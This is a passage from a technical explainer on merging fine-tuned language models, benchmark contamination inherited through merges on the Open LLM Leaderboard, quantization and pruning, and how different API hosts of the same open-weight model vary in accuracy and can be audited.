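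Checkpoints fine-tuned from the same base don't have this problem because their neurons start in the same order and fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly. When Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned every weight of a small Gemma model in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, the cosine similarity between each layer's old and new weights stayed above 0.9998. Weighted averages of two such checkpoints usually work about as well as the checkpoints themselves.

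Models that share a base don't always merge well, however. CodeLlama and Llama-2-Chat both come from Llama 2, but merging them makes performance much worse. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of models that merge poorly because their tokenizers or architectures have come to differ.

### Task vectors and the simplest merges

A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned checkpoint and its base. If W₀ holds the base weights and Wᵢ the weights of checkpoint i, then:

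τᵢ = Wᵢ − W₀

A linear merge is a weighted average of the checkpoints, with coefficients that add up to one:

W = a₁W₁ + a₂W₂ + … + aₙWₙ

Task arithmetic adds the task vectors to the base, multiplied by a strength λ:

W = W₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

With λ = 1/n, this equals a plain average of the n checkpoints. A larger λ moves the model further from its base, and subtracting a task vector can weaken a behaviour.

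Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, combines two checkpoints along an arc instead of a straight line. If Ω is the angle between W₁ and W₂, and t runs from 0 (all W₁) to 1 (all W₂), the formula is:

W = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] W₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] W₂

The average of two vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors. SLERP corrects for this, but the correction is tiny for closely related checkpoints. When the cosine between two sets of weights is above 0.9995, mergekit treats them as parallel and takes an ordinary weighted average. At that threshold, the two methods differ by about one part in 8,000 at the halfway point. This is why Choudhary and colleagues' SLERP merge was almost identical to their linear one.

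### TIES and DARE

Two task vectors can push the same weight in opposite directions, so that adding them cancels part of what each model learned. TIES and DARE are attempts to reduce this interference. The following example uses a base with four weights, all equal to 10, and two task vectors that conflict in the third position:

τ₁ = (4, 1, −3, 0)

τ₂ = (2, 0, 5, −1)

TIES has three steps:

1. Trim. Keep only the largest changes in each task vector and set the rest to zero. Keeping half of them leaves (4, 0, −3, 0) and (2, 0, 5, 0).
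2. Choose a sign. Add up the remaining changes at each position and take the sign of the total. The third position gives −3 + 5 = 2, so the sign is positive and TIES discards the −3.
3. Average. At each position, average the changes that have the chosen sign. The first position gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3. In the third, only the 5 is left, so the result is 5.

The change to the base is therefore (3, 0, 5, 0). Versions of TIES differ in the last step. Hitit and colleagues' formula divides by the total number of parents even where some parents' values have been excluded, which would give 2.5 in the third position.

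DARE (short for "drop and rescale") sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. With p = 0.5, the first entry of τ₁ is equally likely to become 0 or 8, so on average it is still 4. If the random draw keeps the first and third entries of τ₁ and the last two of τ₂, the rescaled vectors are (8, 0, −6, 0) and (0, 0, 10, −2), and their average is (4, 0, 2, −1). DARE makes conflicts in sign rarer, because it sometimes drops one or both of the changes to a weight, but it doesn't resolve the conflicts that remain. DARE-TIES drops entries at random and then chooses signs as TIES does.

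| Method | Merged weights |
|---|---|
| Plain average | (13, 10.5, 11, 9.5) |
| SLERP, halfway | (13.2, 10.7, 11.2, 9.7) |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | (16, 11, 12, 9) |
| TIES, keeping half | (13, 10, 15, 10) |
| DARE, p = 0.5, then averaged (one random draw) | (14, 10, 12, 9) |

In the third position, the plain average nearly cancels the two changes, while TIES applies the second model's change in full and discards the first's. Whether TIES gives the better result depends on what the two changes do, which can't be determined from their sizes and signs.

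### How often a merge beats its parents

Hitit and colleagues tested merging as hobbyists often practise it, with whatever fine-tuned checkpoints are available. They took four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with between three and eight billion weights, and downloaded twelve public fine-tunes of each. They merged 15 random sets each of two, four, six, eight and ten checkpoints, and then all twelve together. They tested six merging methods on 16 benchmarks in which the model chooses among fixed answers, so token limits can't explain the gains.

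The table gives the share of merges that beat the base model and the average change in points:

| Method | 2 checkpoints | 4 checkpoints | 12 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 49%, −0.02 | 88%, +0.50 | 100%, +1.02 |
| TIES | 78%, +0.11 | 85%, +0.14 | 75%, +0.13 |
| Model Stock | 53%, +0.02 | 77%, +0.06 | 100%, +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | 23%, −4.52 | 58%, −2.55 | 100%, +1.07 |
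| TSV-Merge | 22%, −1.41 | 22%, −1.75 | 0%, −2.36 |
| Iso-C | 33%, −0.47 | 30%, −1.23 | 0%, −5.36 |

Model Stock pulls the average back towards the base, more strongly when the checkpoints disagree. The last three methods break the changes to each weight matrix into their main directions and adjust these before adding them to the base. Iso-C, for example, makes every direction equally strong.

The simplest method, which Hitit and colleagues call task arithmetic, was also the most reliable. But their software divided the sum of the task vectors by the number of checkpoints, so with λ = 1 the result was a plain average of the checkpoints' weights. When they turned this division off, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose.

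Most of the task vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, which helps explain why averaging is safe. The average of twelve perpendicular vectors of length L has length L/√12, or about 0.29L, so the merged model stays closer to the base than any of its parents is. Averaging preserves changes that several checkpoints share better than changes found in only one, which may be why the merged model improves on the base.

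Only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes beat their base model, and the average fine-tune scored 1.11 points lower than its base. Merging twelve of them therefore gave a better general model than picking one at random. But a gain of one point is small, and there was only one twelve-checkpoint merge per base model, so each percentage in the last column is based on just four merges.

The comparison with the best parent is less reliable. Hitit and colleagues report that averages of four or more checkpoints usually beat the best single fine-tune for three of the four base models, by up to 1.72 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, which had one unusually strong fine-tune, these averages never did. But Hitit and colleagues also report that 75% of the Qwen3-4B fine-tunes beat the "best" one, which is impossible if it was the best on the same measure. The figures for the other three models range from 17%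 to 67%, so something is wrong with the reference scores.

*MergeBench* measures how much of several specialists' skill a single merged model can keep. Yifei He and colleagues fine-tuned each of eight Llama and Gemma models into five specialists, one each for instruction following, mathematics, languages, coding and safety. They then merged each set of five using eight methods. To score a merged model, they divided its score on each task by the specialist's score and averaged the results. For example, if the specialists score 60 in mathematics and 50 in coding, and the merged model scores 54 and 40, it has kept (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 85% of their performance.

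The best methods kept about 80% with pretrained models of two or three billion weights, and over 90% with models of eight or nine billion. Fisher merging, which weights each parameter by its estimated importance, tended to rank low, as did DARE. Training one model on all five tasks generally worked better on those tasks than merging, but merged models kept more of the base model's general knowledge.

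In *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, Sigrist and Waldis (2025) merged the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B with the versions specialised for mathematics and coding. Most merges scored between their two parents. SLERP did best, while TIES and DARE-TIES did worst and often fell below both parents.

None of the three studies supports the idea that resolving conflicts between weights makes a merge better than a simple average, although TIES did well with two checkpoints in the first study. The results also depend on the settings. Hitit and colleagues ran TIES at a strength of 0.1 because higher values lowered accuracy, but such a low strength leaves TIES little room to improve on the base model. They chose that strength using the same benchmarks they reported, which should, if anything, have favoured TIES.

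### Merges on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Merges filled the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard even though their average gains were small. In January 2024, Maxime Labonne's Marcoro14-7B-slerp, a merge, led among models with about seven billion weights. Labonne also built a tool called automerger. According to kosti's *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*, it picked two models at random from the leaderboard's top 20 and merged them with either SLERP or DARE-TIES.

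People who trained models objected to being ranked alongside merges. In *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models*, ajibawa-2023 complained that soon after someone fully fine-tuned a model, someone else would merge it with others and take the top places. Hugging Face staff declined to create a separate ranking because some merges were good models, but they introduced a "merge" tag that makers could add to a model's page. Staff later said in *Merge tags for MoE models* that they had hidden tagged merges from the leaderboard's default view.

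This gave makers a reason to leave the tag off, and some removed it. In *Announcement*, a post for the leaderboard team, clefourrier said the software would now automatically flag any untagged model it could identify as a merge. The team also thought fine-tuned versions of merges should carry the tag. One user replied with a list of about 40 highly ranked models that seemed to be untagged merges or their descendants, some several generations removed from the original merge.

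### How a parent's inflated score spreads

A model's benchmark score can be too high because its training data included questions from the test, which is called contamination. Merging can pass the inflated score on to models whose makers did no training. The best-known example is Marcoroni-7B-v3, released by the Hugging Face account AIDC-ai-business, which fine-tuned an earlier merge on pairs of better and worse answers.

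In the discussion *[FLAG] AIDC-ai-business/Marcoroni-7B-v3*, Marcoroni's makers named three training datasets, including Nectar and a version of UltraFeedback. According to *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, Nectar and UltraFeedback data contained prompts from TruthfulQA, then one of the leaderboard's benchmarks. One user pointed out that Marcoroni scored five points higher on TruthfulQA than the model it came from. The score of another model, LeoScorpius-7B, rose from 63.95 to 68.83 after fine-tuning on Nectar.

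The makers replied that they had removed possible duplicates from the data. They later deleted the model. Hugging Face marked its results as deleted and closed the discussion without a finding. Contamination is likely but not proven.

By then Marcoroni had many descendants. Labonne had merged it with another model to make Marcoro14-7B-slerp. The company Argilla fine-tuned that merge, and Labonne merged the result again to make Beagle14-7B. According to its model page, Marcoro14-7B-slerp scored 11.11 points higher on TruthfulQA than OpenHermes-2.5, an unrelated fine-tune of the same base, but only 1.59 to 4.68 points higher on three other test suites. This is the pattern to expect from inherited contamination, although the other parent may also have contributed.

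Marcoroni's task vector contains everything its makers' training changed, including anything the model learned from test questions. A plain average with one other checkpoint keeps that vector at half its size, and averaging can't separate memorised answers from useful skills. The merged model can therefore inherit some of the inflated score even if the person merging never sees a test question, though how much survives depends on the models. Choosing parents by their leaderboard scores, as Automerger did by design, increases the risk because contaminated models are more likely to be near the top.

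rishiraj, in *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, criticised Hugging Face for acting too slowly on Marcoroni. In the discussion that followed, Labonne wrote that all such models, including his own, should be flagged, and that he was "embarrassed" to have spread them. He added that the merges still seemed to perform better than uncontaminated models. A contaminated model can be useful, but its score on the affected benchmark is no longer good evidence of how useful it is.

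A second case is clearer because the maker of one model, Turdus, had admitted that it was contaminated. MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, reported that every 7B model ranked above Labonne's NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated. Most were merges that used Turdus, and others used a related model called Garrulus. Hugging Face flagged them all. NeuralBeagle14-7B was itself made from Beagle14-7B, so even that model probably descended from Marcoroni.

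#### What Hugging Face did

In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, natolambert gave staff an early warning that the UltraFeedback dataset was contaminated. Staff asked for a list of affected models and closed the discussion when they didn't receive one. After users traced the ancestry of several top models, staff tested those models, found signs of contamination on TruthfulQA, flagged them and hid flagged models by default. One of them was trinity-v1, a merged model with a parent fine-tuned on Nectar.

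Staff could not easily check every model, because the test needed a reference model for comparison and detailed probabilities that the leaderboard hadn't saved. If makers had declared their models' parents, staff could have tested a few popular ancestors and flagged every model made from them. But staff had no good way to enforce such declarations, and inferring parents from the weights is a separate problem.

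Hugging Face later replaced the benchmarks with harder ones. The new set, which Ng used for RYS-XLarge, didn't include TruthfulQA or GSM8K, the two that had caused the most trouble. The discussion *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard* shows that missing tags remained a problem. In March 2025 burtenshaw, a Hugging Face employee, announced that the leaderboard had been retired. The final rankings stayed online.

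### What a merge can lose

An average benchmark score can hide the loss of a particular behaviour, including one that training added for safety. Choudhary and colleagues made two fine-tunes of Gemma-3-1B-IT. They trained one to grade how harmful a medical request is on a four-level scale, and the other to refuse harmful requests even when these are disguised. They then merged the two with equal weights:

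| Model | Correct harm level | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Fine-tuned to grade harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Fine-tuned to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP merge | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

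The merged models kept nearly all of the refusal training but lost most of the ability to grade harm. The two task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.011, so conflict between them doesn't explain the loss. But the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the other in each layer, partly because its training set was about 29 times as large. Where the two vectors disagreed in sign, TIES kept the refusal vector's sign 73.5% of the time. Equal weights in a merge don't give the parents equal influence if one of them moved much further from the base.

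Random guessing among the four levels would score about 25%. Every merge scored well below that, as did the original model, at 0.3%. The merged models may therefore have stopped giving their answers in the required form, whether or not they also lost the ability to judge harm. Either failure would make a merged model useless to a program that relies on those grades.

Choudhary and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal amounts of training data. The grading score was still no higher than 10.5% for the linear, SLERP and TIES merges. DARE-TIES reached 20.0%, but its refusal rate fell to 29.2%, about the same as the original model's.

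Merging doesn't always weaken refusals. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 120 merged models complied with a fixed set of harmful requests, and found that the effect on safety depended on both the base model and what was merged into it.

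## Compressing a model and serving it through different hosts

Quantization stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits. Developers usually publish weights in 16-bit formats, so a model with 32 billion weights takes up about 64 gigabytes. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a single good graphics card. The smaller version can also generate text faster, because the software has less data to read from memory for each token. Quantization changes nearly all of the weights, though most by very little, whereas Astra's edit changed 131,072 of them.

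### How quantization works

The simplest method takes a block of weights, divides each one by a scale and rounds the result to a whole number. When the model runs, the software multiplies the whole number by the scale again:

ŵ = s × round(w / s)

s = (largest absolute weight in the block) / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

Here w is the original weight, ŵ is the value the model ends up using, s is the scale and b is the number of bits. The file holds only the whole numbers, which run from −127 to 127 at 8 bits and from −7 to 7 at 4 bits, and one scale for each block. Here are two blocks of four weights that differ only in the first weight:

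| | Scale | Ordinary block | Scale | Block with an outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 0.70, −0.32, 0.11, 0.04 | | 7.00, −0.32, 0.11, 0.04 |
| 8 bits | 0.0055 | 0.70, −0.32, 0.11, 0.039 | 0.055 | 7.00, −0.33, 0.11, 0.055 |
| 4 bits | 0.1 | 0.70, −0.30, 0.10, 0 | 1 | 7.00, 0, 0, 0 |

In the ordinary block at 4 bits, dividing the weight −0.32 by the scale of 0.1 gives −3.2, which rounds to −3 and converts back to −0.30. In the other block, the outlier makes the scale ten times as large, so the other three weights all round to zero at 4 bits. At 8 bits they remain nonzero but are less accurate.

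Small blocks limit this damage, because an outlier affects only the weights that share its scale. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) computed a separate scale for each block of 128 consecutive weights. They based it on the difference between the block's largest and smallest weights, which suits blocks that aren't centred on zero. A 16-bit scale for each block adds only an eighth of a bit per weight.

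Methods that improve on plain rounding use sample texts. GPTQ adjusts weights to make up for rounding errors elsewhere in the same matrix, and AWQ rescales the weights that matter most for typical inputs so that rounding harms them less. Neither method trains the model with gradients, but quantization-aware training does, so it counts as retraining.

Software can also quantize the cache, which stores attention data about earlier tokens, and the vectors that pass through the model. When Liu and colleagues compressed the cache of a 7B reasoning model to 4 bits with QuaRot, its average score fell from 63.3 to 6.3. They traced the drop to huge outliers in a few of the model's biases, which are constants it adds to the values it computes. With a second method, which quantized the values before the model added the biases, the score fell by only 1.7 points.

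### Pruning

Pruning removes weights instead of storing them less precisely. One form sets the least important weights to zero, wherever they are. Removing the two smallest weights from the ordinary block above, for example, leaves 0.70, −0.32, 0 and 0. This saves memory and time only if the software can skip the zeros. The other form removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers, which makes the model smaller whatever software runs it. The model still runs without a layer for the same reason it runs with one repeated, but later layers no longer receive what the missing layer added. Developers therefore often fine-tune a model after pruning it, which makes it a retrained model. Liu and colleagues describe quantization as the more popular way to compress a model, because it balances size and performance well.

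### What lower precision costs

Liu and colleagues tested four Qwen models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. The table gives the average score on five benchmarks: AIME-120 (120 problems from a hard mathematics competition), MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The 8-bit versions also have 8-bit activations and an 8-bit cache, while the others have only their weights at lower precision. Each change is for the best method tested:

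| Model size | Original | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 48.7 | +1.0 | −1.4 | −10.7 |
| 7B | 63.3 | +0.9 | +0.6 | −4.5 |
| 14B | 71.9 | +1.0 | −1.6 | −2.8 |
| 32B | 74.5 | +0.6 | −0.8 | −3.2 |

The gains at 8 bits are probably due to chance and to picking the best of several methods. The losses at 3 bits are real, and they are largest for small models.

The choice of method can matter as much as the number of bits. At 8 bits, the 1.5B model lost 4.4 points with the worst method, more than it lost with the best method at 4 bits. At 3 bits, GPTQ lowered the 32B model's LiveCodeBench score from 54.9 to 41.0 but left its GSM8K score almost unchanged.

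Compression usually lowers scores more on harder tasks. With weights, activations and cache all at 4 bits, the 32B model lost 4.2 points on AIME-120, 1.4 on MATH-500 and none on GSM8K. The AIME loss amounts to only five problems, but Liu and colleagues found the same pattern across the five difficulty levels within MATH-500.

Lian, Krichene and colleagues tested newer models in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026). Qwen3-4B averaged 72.5% on six reasoning and coding benchmarks before compression. At 4 bits it scored between 70.7% and 73.2% with the four better methods, but 61.2% with plain rounding. At 3 bits it scored between 45.7% and 67.1%. The larger Qwen3-30B lost at most 0.7 points at 4 bits with any method. Each benchmark had 100 questions or fewer, so differences of a point or two mean little.

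They also found that quantized models write longer reasoning. At 4 bits, Qwen3-4B's reasoning was 5% to 12% longer with the better methods and 43% longer with plain rounding. At 3 bits with AWQ, its reasoning on MBPP grew from about 4,700 tokens to 49,600, while its score fell from 92% to 41%. The extra length can cancel the speed gained from quantization. Although 4-bit software can produce tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, one 4-bit version took 292 seconds to finish a benchmark that the original finished in 285.

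Liu and colleagues found that quantizing to 4 bits did not make answers longer, though lower precision did. The two studies used different models and sampling. Lian and colleagues always took the most probable token, which may make repetition more likely. A tester should still check for longer answers, because a token limit that suits the original model could cut off more of the quantized model's answers. Measuring how many answers finish, and separately how accurate the finished ones are, would show this.

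Even compressing a model to 8 bits can substantially reduce its performance. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025), which tested small and mostly older models, found losses of 1–4% in most cases, but an 8-bit version of Microsoft's Phi-2 lost 17% on classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

The cache holds data about every earlier token, so it grows with the length of the text. On AIME-120, the 14B and 32B models in Liu and colleagues' tests wrote more than 10,000 tokens per answer, and compressing the cache to 4 bits with a suitable method didn't lower their scores. This is good evidence about long answers but weaker evidence about long documents, where the model has to find a few relevant facts in a text it didn't write.

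### Level averages and changed answers

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After quantization, it gets 40 of those wrong but correctly answers 38 that it used to miss. Its score falls only from 70.0% to 69.8%, although 78 answers have switched between right and wrong. Some wrong answers may also have changed to different wrong answers, which doesn't affect the score. A user who relied on one of the 40 lost answers is worse off even though the score barely changed.

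Such changes arise because rounding slightly shifts the probability of every possible next token. Usually the most likely token stays the same. But when two tokens are nearly tied, as happens many times in a long chain of reasoning, the shift can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

Averages over several benchmarks can hide changes in the same way. In Lian and colleagues' tests, a 4-bit version of Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning model averaged 38.7%, against 38.1% for the original. The 4-bit version scored 13 points lower on 30 AIME questions and 11 points higher on 100 GPQA Diamond questions, though with so few questions, chance could explain much of both changes.

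Even without quantization, a model can give different answers after a restart, because servers process requests in batches and add up numbers in varying orders. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measured how many answers change for this reason in two models, Clef and Clef-flash. The prediction before any results were seen was that 8-bit versions would be indistinguishable from the original within this noise, but both 8-bit versions of Clef-flash changed more answers than restarts did. Three of the four 4-bit versions of the two models also lost accuracy.

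Compressing a larger model can be better than using a smaller one, even if compression loses a few correct answers. Liu and colleagues found that a 32B model at 3 bits beat a 7B model at 16 bits, with about the same file size, by around 17 points on LiveCodeBench. The advantage may be limited to hard tasks. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, 4-bit versions of a larger model beat 8-bit versions of a smaller one by 5.0 to 6.4 points on the harder half of the tasks, but trailed by 0.6 to 1.2 points on the easier half. That comparison was exploratory, and the versions weren't closely matched in size.

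### One model name, many services

Most people who use a large open-weight model don't run it themselves but send requests to a host, a company that runs the model and sells access to it. Users see only the text the host returns, so they can't compare weight files. Hosts may use different precision, chat templates, token limits and software under the same model name.

In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosts through AI Ping, a service that measures them. Of the 29 hosts it listed in late 2025, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3 or R1. Their prices tended to stay close to the developer's, but the hosts varied more in speed, in how much text they accepted and in how they reported errors. Li and colleagues did not compare the quality of the answers.

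In August 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis compared different hosts of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) lists the results for the 2025 AIME, which has 30 problems, in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*. Six hosts had a median score of 93.3% over 32 runs, while Amazon scored 83.3% and Microsoft Azure 80.0%. CompactifAI, which sells compressed models advertised as keeping their original accuracy, scored 36.7%.

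Azure's problem was in its serving software, not the weights. Its servers ran an older version of vLLM, a popular free program for serving models. That version ignored the user's setting for reasoning effort, so users who asked for high effort got medium. Azure updated the software, and within days its score was also 93.3%.

Artificial Analysis now publishes an index that compares hosts with a copy of the model it runs itself. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes three tests with equal weight: 500 tasks in which the model calls tools, 250 very hard academic questions, and 25 questions about sets of documents around 100,000 tokens long. A score of 100% means that the host matches the reference copy. These are the results for three models in November 2026, from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, *GLM-5.3 (Max)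 API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* and *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*:

| Model | Services with a score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 15 | 78% | 104% |
| GLM-5.3 | 25 | 67% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | 95% | 101% |

Most services are close to the reference. For GLM-5.3, 22 of the 25 services scored between 95% and 99%, and the other three scored 67%, 73% and 77%. A score slightly above 100% probably reflects chance or a small difference in setup, not a better model. The long-document test asks each of its 25 questions 25 times, so the average for those questions is precise, but they are a narrow sample of what people do with long documents.

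Price is a poor guide to accuracy. The GLM-5.3 service with the highest cost per task, $34.52, had the lowest score, while the cheapest, at $0.45, scored 96%. Low precision doesn't explain the spread in scores either, at least for this model, since the two GLM-5.3 services that the host Supernova labels as 4-bit both scored 99%.

Settings and software seem to matter more. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported at the index's launch that some hosts of an earlier model, GLM-5.2, cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning. Those with the strictest limits scored half the reference or less on the hard questions. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b handled tool calls badly and scored 22% on the tool-calling test, against 37% for the reference. Others produced far fewer reasoning tokens at the same requested effort. A user might blame the model for any of these faults.

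### Moonshot AI's tests for hosts

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, released its own tests after users complained about how Kimi K2 worked on other companies' servers. *K2 Vendor Verifier* describes the first, which covers tool calls. A model calls a tool by writing a structured instruction, such as one to search the web, that other software carries out. The test sends 4,000 requests to a host and to Moonshot's own service.

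One is whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's. Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's model also made, and recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host's model also made. The test combines them into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The other measurement is the share of tool calls that follow the required format. These are some results for Kimi K2 Thinking from 15 November 2025:

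| Host | Tool calls | F1 | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,958 | (reference) | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 73% or more | 100% |
| Together | 1,893 | 73% or more | 84.6% |
| NovitaAI | 1,778 | 72.2% | 96.5% |
| Chutes | 3,657 | 68.1% | 83.1% |

Even Moonshot's own service averaged an F1 score of only 76% when compared with itself, because the model's answers are partly random, so Moonshot accepts anything above 73%. NovitaAI's 72.2% is just below that threshold, while Chutes has a clear fault. Chutes's F1 score and the two totals imply that its model called a tool on about 98% of the requests where Moonshot's did, but also on about 85% of those where Moonshot's did not.

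The opposite happened with an earlier model, Kimi K2 0905, on the host Nebius. The model made 644 tool calls there, compared with 1,274 on Moonshot, and its F1 score was 50.6%. Groq's calls all had the correct format, but it still failed on F1, scoring 69.5% when the minimum for that model was 80%.

Format errors appear to come largely from the serving software. For Kimi K2 0905, four hosts got the format right in about 72–73% of calls. Moonshot's own tests of vLLM and SGLang, another free serving program, gave similar rates of 76% and 73%. Moonshot advises hosts to use guided encoding, in which the software blocks any token that would break the required format. This can bring the format score close to 100% without changing the model's weights.

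The newer Kimi Vendor Verifier tests more than tool calls. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported came from wrong sampling settings, so the suite first checks that a host enforces the right temperature and top-p. It then runs five benchmarks, covering reading text in images, other questions about images, competition mathematics, tool calls and software engineering. The mathematics test allows answers of up to 98,304 tokens because some cache and quantization faults appear only in long answers. Moonshot's own service scores 98.4% on this test, and a host should come close. The full suite takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics cards each.

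Moonshot sells access to its models, so it competes with the hosts whose results it compares with its own. However, it has published most of the tests, so a host that disputes a result can run them too. The software engineering test is an exception, because it depends on an environment that Moonshot hasn't released.

### Testing whether a host serves the reference model

A benchmark can miss a change that alters many answers but leaves the average level. A more sensitive test compares the answers themselves. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe one that needs only the text a host returns. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several answers to each prompt from both. The test then measures how far apart the two sets of answers are:

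D = (average similarity between two reference answers) + (average similarity between two host answers) − 2 × (average similarity between a reference answer and a host answer)

The best measure of similarity that Gao and colleagues tried counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with "the cat sat down" and "the cat sat still", and the host answers "a dog ran off" and "a dog ran home". The two answers from each source match in three positions out of four, a similarity of 0.75. No reference answer matches a host answer in any position, so D = 0.75 + 0.75 − 0 = 1.5. If the host served the same model, its answers would on average be as similar to the reference answers as those are to each other, and D would be close to zero.

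D is rarely exactly zero, because the answers are partly random. To find out how large D can get by chance, Gao and colleagues took two samples from the reference model, computed D, and repeated this 1,000 times. A host fails if its D is larger than 95% of these values, so a host serving exactly the right model would still fail one test in 20.

Trials with known changes used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage. The host and the original model each gave ten answers per prompt, of up to 50 tokens each. The changes were 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, and a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in the text. With 250 answers from the host, the median detection rate was 77.4%. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were about programming,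 unlike the prompts.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They lowered the false-alarm rate to 1% and accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as correct. Eleven services failed, whereas fewer than one failure would be expected if all 31 had served the correct weights. All of Perplexity's services failed, and one gave answers that differed from the reference about as much as a different model's would. All of Together AI's services passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. An audit on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

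The test misses some changes. It was much worse at detecting the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, but this matters little to users because 16 bits is the usual precision. When Gao and colleagues compared characters instead of tokens, as they had to with commercial hosts, the test caught a swap between two closely related Llama models only about three-quarters of the time. Because the test uses 50-token answers, it also can't detect a host that cuts off reasoning after 10,000 tokens, one of the most damaging faults Artificial Analysis found.

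A host can fail the test without giving worse answers. On programming problems, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. The test is better for deciding which hosts to examine more closely than for ranking them.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a newer test by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one answer per prompt from the host, but typically 100 from the reference model. The test uses the reference model's probabilities to score how expected each answer is. If the host serves the same model, the score of its answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the other 100. The test requires fewer paid requests, but the tester has to run the reference model and read its probabilities.

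### Unannounced changes in closed models

Nobody outside the company has a reference copy of a closed model, so users can only notice that answers have changed and wait for an explanation. Anthropic gave one in September 2025, after several weeks in which its Claude models sometimes performed badly.

For 56.5 hours, from 25 to 28 August, an update to the software that runs Claude Opus 4.1 degraded its responses to some requests. In a notice that Willison quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Anthropic told users that they might have seen "lower intelligence, malformed responses or issues with tool calling". Anthropic reversed the update. The older Opus 4 had also been affected.

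Other faults took longer to find. According to Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), the company had identified the causes by 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that day, attributes the faults to three infrastructure bugs. Some users had suspected the company of saving money at busy times, but Anthropic wrote that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load".

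Many companies give each version of a closed model a dated or numbered name so that developers can keep using the same one. Willison notes that Anthropic has said it doesn't change a model's weights after release without changing the version number. But the software that ran the weights changed while the name stayed the same, and the answers to some requests got worse. Nothing in Anthropic's explanation suggests that it broke its promise, which covers only the weights. A developer who had chosen a fixed version wasn't protected from the software change and couldn't check whether the weights had stayed the same.

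A second incident, in spring 2026, was caused by changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rather than to the weights or the servers. Users complained for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that their symptoms varied widely because three separate changes had affected different users at different times. One change was meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. Willison (2026) explains in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that a bug made the software delete it again at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* adds that the API, through which developers reach the model directly, was unaffected, so testing the model through it would not have revealed the problem.

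Outsiders can still check a closed model for changes by comparing its answers with ones it gave earlier. Gao and colleagues' test can do this if someone saved a sample of the earlier answers, but it can't show whether the weights, the software or a hidden instruction changed. A provider might also treat customers differently at the same time. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* checked for this by asking the same questions from three accounts each on ChatGPT, Gemini and two Claude models, at about the same time. It found no statistically reliable differences between accounts, though ChatGPT's scores varied the most, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

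## Recording which version a score belongs to

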